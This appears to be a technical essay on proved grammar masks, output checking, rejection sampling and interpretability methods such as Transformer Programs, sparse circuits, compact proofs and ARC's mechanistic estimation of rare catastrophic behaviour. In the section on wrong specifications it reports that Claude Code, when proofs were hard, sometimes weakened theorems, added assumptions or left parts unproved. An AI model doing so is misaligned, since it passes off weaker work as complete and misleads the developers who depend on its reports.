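Proof-carrying code is a way to check software from an untrusted source. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the recipient publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read. The producer attaches a proof that the code follows the policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the code. Necula's example is a hand-optimized routine that adds up the integers in a list. The proof relies on the fact that, at the start of every pass through the loop, one register contains the rest of the list and another contains an integer.

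If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If it succeeds, the code is still safe. The recipient only has to trust the policy and the program that checks proofs. But the policy covers safety rather than correctness, so an altered routine could pass the check and return the wrong sum.

A generator could also attach a witness to each output. A generator of planar graphs, for instance, could draw each graph without crossing edges to show that it is planar.

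### What the Lean proof covers

For grammar masks, the main example of a generator proved correct is Bhat and colleagues' Lean version of GreatGramma, the engine that precomputes tables of terminal sequences. They believe theirs is the first machine-checked proof of a complete grammar-masking algorithm for language models.

The theorem states that after any viable prefix, the mask allows exactly the tokens that keep the prefix viable, and allows the end token exactly when the text is already valid. It applies to any vocabulary, lexer and parser that meet its assumptions, so a new grammar requires only a proof that those assumptions hold.

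Some of these assumptions are easy to meet. Every character must also be a token, and no token or terminal may be empty. The lexer and parser must have no dead states, which means every state they can reach can lead to an accepting one.

The most restrictive assumption is that the language has a universal separator, a whitespace character that always ends the terminal before it, belongs to no other terminal, and that the parser ignores. Suppose a program begins with the keyword `let` and the parser needs a name next. Writing `x` straight after `let` gives `letx`, which the lexer reads as a single name. With a separator, the text can continue as `let x`. Because a separator allows any terminal to follow any other, the text can always continue with the terminals the parser needs, so GreatGramma only has to consider the terminals that a token completes and one more after them. Without a separator,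 the parser might need a sequence of terminals that the lexer can't produce, and the mask could lead to a dead end.

JSON can't use a space as the separator because quoted strings may contain spaces, but it can use a line break, which JSON strings must escape. Bhat and colleagues proved that a small JSON-like grammar with the line break as its separator meets all the assumptions. They warn that Python and YAML may not meet them, because line breaks and indentation carry meaning in those languages. The theorem may therefore not cover the Python grammar that Park and colleagues used to measure GreatGramma's speed.

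The proof also assumes a finished lexer and parser, and doesn't show that they match the grammar someone wrote down. It doesn't cover the program that Park and colleagues timed, which is about 900 lines of Python, so users of that program have a proof of the method but not of the code. The Lean version was written for a clear proof rather than for speed, and one of its searches can take exponential time. The whole Lean development is about 9,400 lines, ten times the length of the Python program.

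### The end-of-stream bug

Bhat and colleagues found the bug while trying to prove that the published lexer met its specification. Their example is the pattern `(ab)*a`, which means any number of copies of `ab` followed by `a`. It matches `a`, `aba` and `ababa`, but not `ab`. An automaton for it needs only two states. It starts in q₀, moves to the accepting state q₁ when it reads `a`, and returns to q₀ when it reads `b`.

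The lexer must also accept an empty text, in case the grammar allows one. The published design did this by accepting the end token in q₀. That is correct at the start, but the automaton returns to q₀ after every `b`, so it also accepts the end token at those points.

| Text so far | State | Can the text end here? | Published lexer | Corrected lexer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | q₀ | yes, if the grammar allows an empty text | accepts the end token | accepts the end token |
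| `a` | q₁ | yes | accepts | accepts |
| `ab` | q₀ | no, the terminal is unfinished | accepts | rejects |
| `aba` | q₁ | yes | accepts | accepts |

The correction gives the lexer a separate starting state that no character leads back to, so the lexer can distinguish an empty text from one that has returned to q₀.

Park and colleagues had tested their program heavily but said they couldn't guarantee it was free of bugs. Tests on ordinary programming languages would rarely have revealed this bug. The usual automaton for a number, for example, leaves the starting state at the first digit and never returns to it. Only an unusual pattern triggers the error, so tests could easily miss it, but the proof had to cover every pattern.

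### Failures in other engines

Park and colleagues also tried XGrammar on the three grammars from their speed tests. It failed to compile the Java grammar, and on the other two it either entered an endless loop or crashed during generation. SynCode made errors on Go with all three vocabularies tested, and Park and colleagues suspect that SynCode's limit on the length of terminal sequences caused them.

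These results are for versions from early 2025, and XGrammar has since run on a Java grammar in tests of parser stack classification. Park and colleagues also had to translate the grammars by hand into each engine's format, which could have caused some of the failures. Still, Bhat and colleagues reasonably take the results as a sign that errors arise easily where tokens and terminals don't align.

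A proof of the mask and a check on the finished text protect against different failures:

| Failure | Proof of the mask | Check on the finished text |
|---|---|---|
| The engine loops forever | prevents it | has no text to check |
| The mask lets the text end too early | prevents it | catches it |
| The mask blocks a valid token | prevents it | can't detect it |
| The text reaches the length limit | doesn't prevent it | catches it if the text is incomplete |
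| The grammar allows unwanted content | doesn't prevent it | catches it only by testing more than the grammar |

The third row is the strongest argument for a proof. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that an incomplete mask can make generated code worse. Its remedies were to complete the mask or to train the model to suit it. A developer can look for wrongly blocked tokens by feeding known valid texts through the mask one token at a time, but this test can't show that there are none. Park and colleagues did this with five programs per grammar to measure speed.

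### How many attempts rejection needs

If attempts are independent and a share p of outputs is valid, rejection takes 1/p attempts on average. The first k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so an unlucky run can take several times as long as the average.

| Share of valid outputs (p) | Average attempts | Attempts for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 |
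| 10% | 10 | 44 |
| 1% | 100 | 459 |

The probability p that an output is valid can fall quickly as outputs get longer. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, it needs an average of 2.7 attempts to write 100 tokens correctly, 152 attempts for 500 tokens, and about 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

If generating an object without a mask takes time g, checking it takes time c, and a mask adds time m, then rejection takes (g + c)/p on average, where p is the probability that an object passes the check. Generating with the mask takes g + m. With the Circuit Transformer's times and a check that takes almost no time, rejection is faster whenever p is above g/(g + m) = 0.010/0.018, or about 56%. On random circuits, p was 97.4%.

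This calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. A model that always takes the most probable token repeats the same failure, so rejection requires random sampling. Some requests are also much harder than others. If every problem in the quantum-circuit study by Saeedi and colleagues had the average p of 7%, 100 attempts would have solved 99.9% of the problems instead of the actual 21%. Even if the average of 1/p across all requests seems acceptable, the loop may therefore run almost indefinitely on many of them.

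### What clean tests can show

A developer may instead test a sample of outputs and then stop checking. If the failure rate is f, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

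In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a complication rate above 3%.

For the 10,240 random circuits in the Circuit Transformer's test, the limit is 3/10,240, or about 0.03%. Leaving out the 1.14% of runs that never finished hardly changes this figure. If these tests were the only evidence, a company that generated a million circuits might still get up to about 300 with the wrong function. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The result would hold only for similar circuits and the same weights, so each round of training would require new tests.

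The proof behind the mask covers every finished circuit, so it has no such limit. Checking every output also avoids the statistical question.

### When to use which

| Question | In favour of a proved mask | In favour of checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| How often is an unmasked output valid? | rarely | usually |
| Can the system try again? | no | yes |
| Can a program judge partial objects? | yes, quickly and exactly | no, or only roughly |
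| How long does a check on a finished object take? | too long to repeat | very little |
| How often do the rules change? | rarely, or only in ways the proof covers | often |

Retrying is impossible when someone acts on the output before it is finished. For example, if an application shows text to a user as the model writes it, the rejected text will already be on the screen. Retrying is also hard under a strict deadline, because even if each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, about one request in 128 needs more than seven attempts.

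Analogue circuits are at the other extreme, because only a simulation of the finished design shows whether it works. Each simulation took about 0.3 seconds in the ARCS tests, which is practical for a few candidates but not for thousands. A structural mask can avoid wasting simulations on circuits that aren't connected.

Sometimes no practical check exists. A logic circuit, for example, may have too many inputs to test every row of its truth table. A generator that changes the circuit only through rewrite rules that preserve its function doesn't need such a check.

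Changes to the rules are a problem mainly for a proof tied to one set of rules. The theorem about GreatGramma covers a class of grammars, and the Circuit Transformer's argument covers every truth table a user can supply. But a new kind of rule, such as a limit on the number of gates, requires a new way to judge partial objects and a new proof, whereas a checker only has to count the gates in the finished circuit.

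### Why it makes sense to run both

A mask keeps p close to 1, so a final check after it rarely rejects an output. The check is often fast. Testing a circuit with eight inputs and 26 gates on all 256 input combinations takes about 6,700 gate evaluations, far less arithmetic than one run of an 88-million-parameter network.

The check also catches failures that the proof doesn't cover, including text cut off at the length limit and invalid output caused by a grammar that breaks one of the theorem's assumptions or an engine that ignores part of a schema. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that even an exact mask guarantees only that completed strings belong to the grammar, not that generation ends or that a program does the right thing. A properly proved mask should never let a malformed finished text through, so if a finished text fails the check, either an assumption is false or the running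 code differs from the code in the proof.

Suppose a faulty mask makes one output in 10,000 invalid, and a faulty checker misses one invalid output in 1,000. If the faults are unrelated, only one output in ten million is both invalid and undetected. But if the mask and the checker use the same faulty parser, the checker may miss every error the mask makes. The checker should therefore use separately written code, or at least the parser of the program that will receive the output.

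### When the specification is wrong

A common objection to such guarantees is that an output can meet the specification and still be wrong. Leroy gives the example of a program that must print a prime number. If the source program prints 7 and the compiled one prints 11, the compiled program still meets the specification, although the compiler has changed what the program does. The objection applies to both approaches, because a mask and a checker built from the same weather schema will both accept Paris when the user asked about Rome.

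A proof also depends on its model of the world outside the program. Rinard's compiler stored values in x18, a processor register that Apple's macOS reserves for its own use. The model behind the proofs described the hardware but not the operating system, so a proof could easily have missed this error. A certificate checker based on the same model could have missed it too. A test found the error by running a compiled program on a real machine, where it gave a different result from the reference version.

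When an AI system writes the proofs, someone also has to read what they prove. Rinard reports that when a proof was difficult, Claude Code sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left parts unproved. Lean checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that it is the theorem the developer wanted. So Rinard still had to read the specifications, though not the proofs or the verified code.

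Mistakes in a specification are usually easier to find and fix with a checker. If a rule is too strict, the checker rejects good outputs, and a developer can notice the problem by reading them. A mask prevents the model from writing those outputs, so the only sign may be a low feasible mass at some steps. If a rule is too loose, both approaches let bad outputs through. Adding the missing rule to the checker may take one line, such as one that compares the city in the answer with the city in the request. Adding it to the mask requires working out which partial texts can still satisfy it.

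## What a guarantee on outputs reveals about the model

A guarantee on outputs can tell a user that a circuit is correct or that a file will parse. It can't tell a researcher what the network has learned. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Validity by construction holds for all weights, including random ones, which record nothing about the task.
2. An observation is evidence about the weights only if some weights make it more likely than others.
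3. All weights make the validity of a finished output equally certain, so that validity is no evidence about the weights.

Without a mask, the trained model from the opening section writes a balanced string of four brackets about 97% of the time, while choosing each bracket by coin flip produces one 12.5% of the time. A balanced string is therefore almost eight times as likely under the trained model as under coin flips, and ten in a row are about 800 million times as likely. With a sound and complete mask, both methods produce a balanced string every time, so checking whether their outputs are balanced can't distinguish them, however many outputs are checked.

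The random-weights test of ARCS showed in practice that a model's validity rate with the mask on is not evidence of what the model has learned. The rate becomes informative when the mask is switched off. Without its mask, the Circuit Transformer computed the right function for 97.4% of random circuits, which untrained weights would almost never do.

With masking, the weights still determine which valid object the model produces, how small its circuits are and how often it finishes before the length limit.

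### What an interpreter gains

Valid outputs are easier to study because a program can read them, run them and compare what they do. This helps with experiments on the network itself. If a researcher switches off one neuron in the Circuit Transformer, every finished circuit still computes the required function, so the researcher can measure the damage by counting extra gates and unfinished runs.

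The guarantee also narrows the search for the cause of an error. If a generator with a proved mask returns a malformed object, developers can rule out the weights as the cause. They can rule out the mask when the object is well formed but wrong, since the mask only ensures that objects are well formed.

Some systems also produce a plan that people can read. In CircuitSynth, a user can compare the sampled plan with the finished text. If the plan has the right attributes but the text contradicts them, the error came from the language model. But the user can't tell from the plan why the error happened.

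### What a mask hides

Suppose a schema requires a patient's age as a whole number, but the document doesn't include the age. Without a mask, the model might put 95% of its probability on `null`, which a checker would reject, and 2% on `40`. The mask blocks `null` and rescales the rest, so `40` now has a probability of 0.02/0.05, or 40%. If the sampler picks it, the user sees an ordinary age and no sign that the model had put most of its probability on `null`.

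An invalid attempt can be a sign that the model is uncertain, and the mask removes that sign from the output. Skinnider uses the same kind of signal to explain why discarding invalid molecules helps.

The program could keep the signal by logging the feasible mass at every step and returning it with the output. In this example, the log would show 0.05 at the age field. The program already has the token probabilities, so this would add only one sum per step. Reddy and colleagues used feasible mass to explain losses of accuracy, not to flag individual answers, so someone would still have to test whether low values predict wrong answers.

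False alarms seem likely. A model that would otherwise begin with a polite sentence gives `{` a low probability, even if it gives every value that follows a high one. Comparing each field with the same field in other outputs might separate formatting habits from uncertainty about content. Some systems would also need a different log. The type-checking sampler of Mündler and colleagues never computes the full mask, but it could record the total probability of the tokens it rejected. A SELFIES decoder could count the symbols it changed or ignored. The simplest remedy for the missing age is a schema that allows `null`.

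### Transformers that convert to code

Constraints can also apply to the inside of a network. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that a program can convert exactly into Python. These models, called Transformer Programs, keep information in named variables, whereas an ordinary transformer passes it between layers as long lists of numbers that any component can mix. Each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, reads a few chosen variables, applies a simple matching rule and writes its result to a new variable. The other layers work as lookup tables.

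In one task, the input is a string such as `a1b2b2a`, and the model must output the number that followed the last letter earlier in the string, here 1. The first attention head in the learned program copies the previous token to each position, so the `1` is labelled `a`. The second head finds a number labelled with the current letter and copies it to the output.

The guarantee of readable code holds for any weights that satisfy the constraints, so we can't tell from the guarantee alone what a network has learned. We can learn that from the code itself, because different weights produce different code.

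Friedman and colleagues' programs scored above 99% on five of seven small tasks, such as sorting and reversing a string. Their lowest score was 75.7%, for listing tokens by frequency. On longer inputs with larger vocabularies, the programs scored as much as 50 points lower than ordinary transformers. Their code could also be hard to follow. A sorting program of about 300 lines relied partly on rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions.

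Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, returned to these models with stricter tests. One program, which had to count how often each value appears in its input, got every answer right on a random test set. A solver then found that it answers six when given seven copies of the number 4. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers, in effect an incomplete mask, stops at six because no training example had needed a seven.

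Another model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000, so a random test could easily miss the failures. In all 42, some value appeared six or seven times. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with large counts and retrained five models, all five produced the correct output for every possible input.

The program for listing values by frequency was much harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. It counts the fours correctly. Without that count, the scores for the second position are 15.89 for 3 and 15.80 for 4. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program outputs 4 again. This explains one error, but the program has more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues did not recover its whole algorithm.

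Conversion also complicates training, because the network starts with blends of several possible rules and has to settle on one rule from each blend. Partway through training, an addition model got 90.5% of answers right using blended rules, while the Python program extracted from it then got 14.2%.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted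 text equally well.

One circuit needs only nine connections to determine whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to produce the matching closing mark.

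Another circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text and predicts `]]` if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues inferred that this method should fail in two situations, and it did. A very long nested list dilutes the average, so the model predicts `]`. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment raise the average, so the model predicts `]]` at the end of a flat list. The dilution also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

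A grammar mask would have hidden the second failure by blocking `]]` at the end of a flat list, and the output would look as if the model could count brackets. The mask would not block a single `]` in a nested list, because the second bracket could still follow.

The training method guarantees only the number of nonzero weights, so experiments have to test whether the resulting circuits make sense. Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they froze everything outside each circuit at its average value, and that removing the circuit seriously damaged the model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect test of whether the circuit describes what the model really does. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the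 most capable ordinary ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights have a simple explanation. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. For one weight, the changes were mostly near words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted". A function passed if restoring the weight only in the places the function picked out undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the function also held up on new text.

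| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| A second sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the second model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Even a description that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

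### Exact probabilities, unlabelled parts

Probabilistic circuits also have these difficulties. A program can calculate their probabilities exactly, but that doesn't give their parts a meaning. In the earlier circuit for the distribution over "A or B", the first branch is "A is true", with weight 0.6. Another circuit could split on B instead, with a first branch "B is true" and weight 0.58. With suitable weights lower down, the two circuits give the same answer to every question about A and B, so you can't tell from the answers whether the model splits on A or on B.

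In a PSDD, a node such as "KR without Logic" has a meaning because the compiler derived it from the formula. The 524,288 hidden states of a large hidden Markov model have no such labels. Renumbering them would leave every probability unchanged, and finding out what one represents takes the same kind of investigation as it does for a neuron.

### Explanations that stay the same

Researchers usually find an interpretability circuit using a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and small changes to the set can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. Its method runs an existing circuit search 1,000 times, and each example has a 60% chance of being left out of each run. The method keeps a component, such as a neuron, only if more than 95% of the runs select it, and makes no decision about components with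 mixed results.

The guarantee follows from the examples that each run leaves out. If someone replaces one photograph, the 60% of runs without it can't change. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 40 points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. For larger changes, the formula is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where r is the number of changes covered, τ is the required share of runs and p is the chance of leaving out an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Other settings covered as many as 59 changes.

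The theorem as printed seems slightly too strong. It rules out any change in the decision about a component, but a component at 60% would keep its majority and still miss the 95% threshold.

Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model works. For example, a search that always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable but explain nothing.

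On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full image model recognized 7% of the objects, while the certified circuits scored 94%. Anani and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The circuits also don't reproduce the model's behaviour on these photographs, because they correctly classify most of the ones the model gets wrong.

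*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to certifying faithfulness. Its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of a picture. According to Anani and colleagues, the method is limited to small models and datasets because it requires exact verification.

### Proofs that use the weights

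In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so among 30, 29, 29 and 29, the 30 still gets about 53% of the attention.

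The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is right on every mixture of those sequences. The shortest proofs use more of the explanation of how the network works, for example by treating attention as depending only on a number's size. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof uses the worst case.

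| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The reasoning in each proof holds for any weights in this kind of network, but the percentage is calculated from one network's weights. Random weights would give a low percentage because the network would be inaccurate. The random-weights test gives the opposite result for a mask, whose guarantee holds whatever the weights are.

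The percentage also indicates how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found that guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks that more closely fitted the simplified account of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

Scaling up is the main difficulty. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network usually partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suggest that estimates of typical behaviour might work where worst-case proofs fail.

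### Estimating behaviour without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing estimates of this kind to work out how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to appear in any test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million samples in total.

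ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher explains this as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The explanation behind such an estimate doesn't have to make sense to people. It could be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them on any input. The method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each neuron's value, how pairs of neurons vary together and, if needed, relationships among larger groups. In wide random networks, the neurons' values roughly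 follow a bell curve, so a few of these quantities are enough.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with similar effort.

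Training breaks the assumption behind this method, because it can make particular relationships among many neurons important. ARC's *AlgoZoo* describes attempts to analyze tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and lists of two numbers, ARC used the weights to derive an error rate of about one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. For a network with 432 weights, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate as efficiently as sampling does.

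The table compares these methods with validity by construction.

| Method | What it certifies | For which inputs | Do the weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity by construction | Every finished output is in the valid set | Every request the rules cover | no |
| Transformer Programs | The final network converts to equivalent code | All inputs the network accepts | not for the conversion, but they determine the code |
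| Weight-sparse training | Most weights are zero | Does not depend on inputs | not for the sparsity, but they determine the circuits |
| Certified Circuits | The selected components keep a majority when examples change | Sets of examples within r changes of the original | yes |
| Circuits with verified agreement | The circuit agrees with the full model | A continuous region of inputs | yes |
| Compact proofs | Accuracy is at least a stated level | The whole input distribution, on average | yes |
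| Mechanistic estimation | Nothing about one network, but the estimate is accurate on average | A stated distribution of inputs | yes |

Masking leaves some questions open, such as how often the generator fails to finish, and only the last kinds of method could answer them without testing. But the Circuit Transformer has 88 million weights, about 200,000 times as many as the network that ARC has not yet managed to explain.
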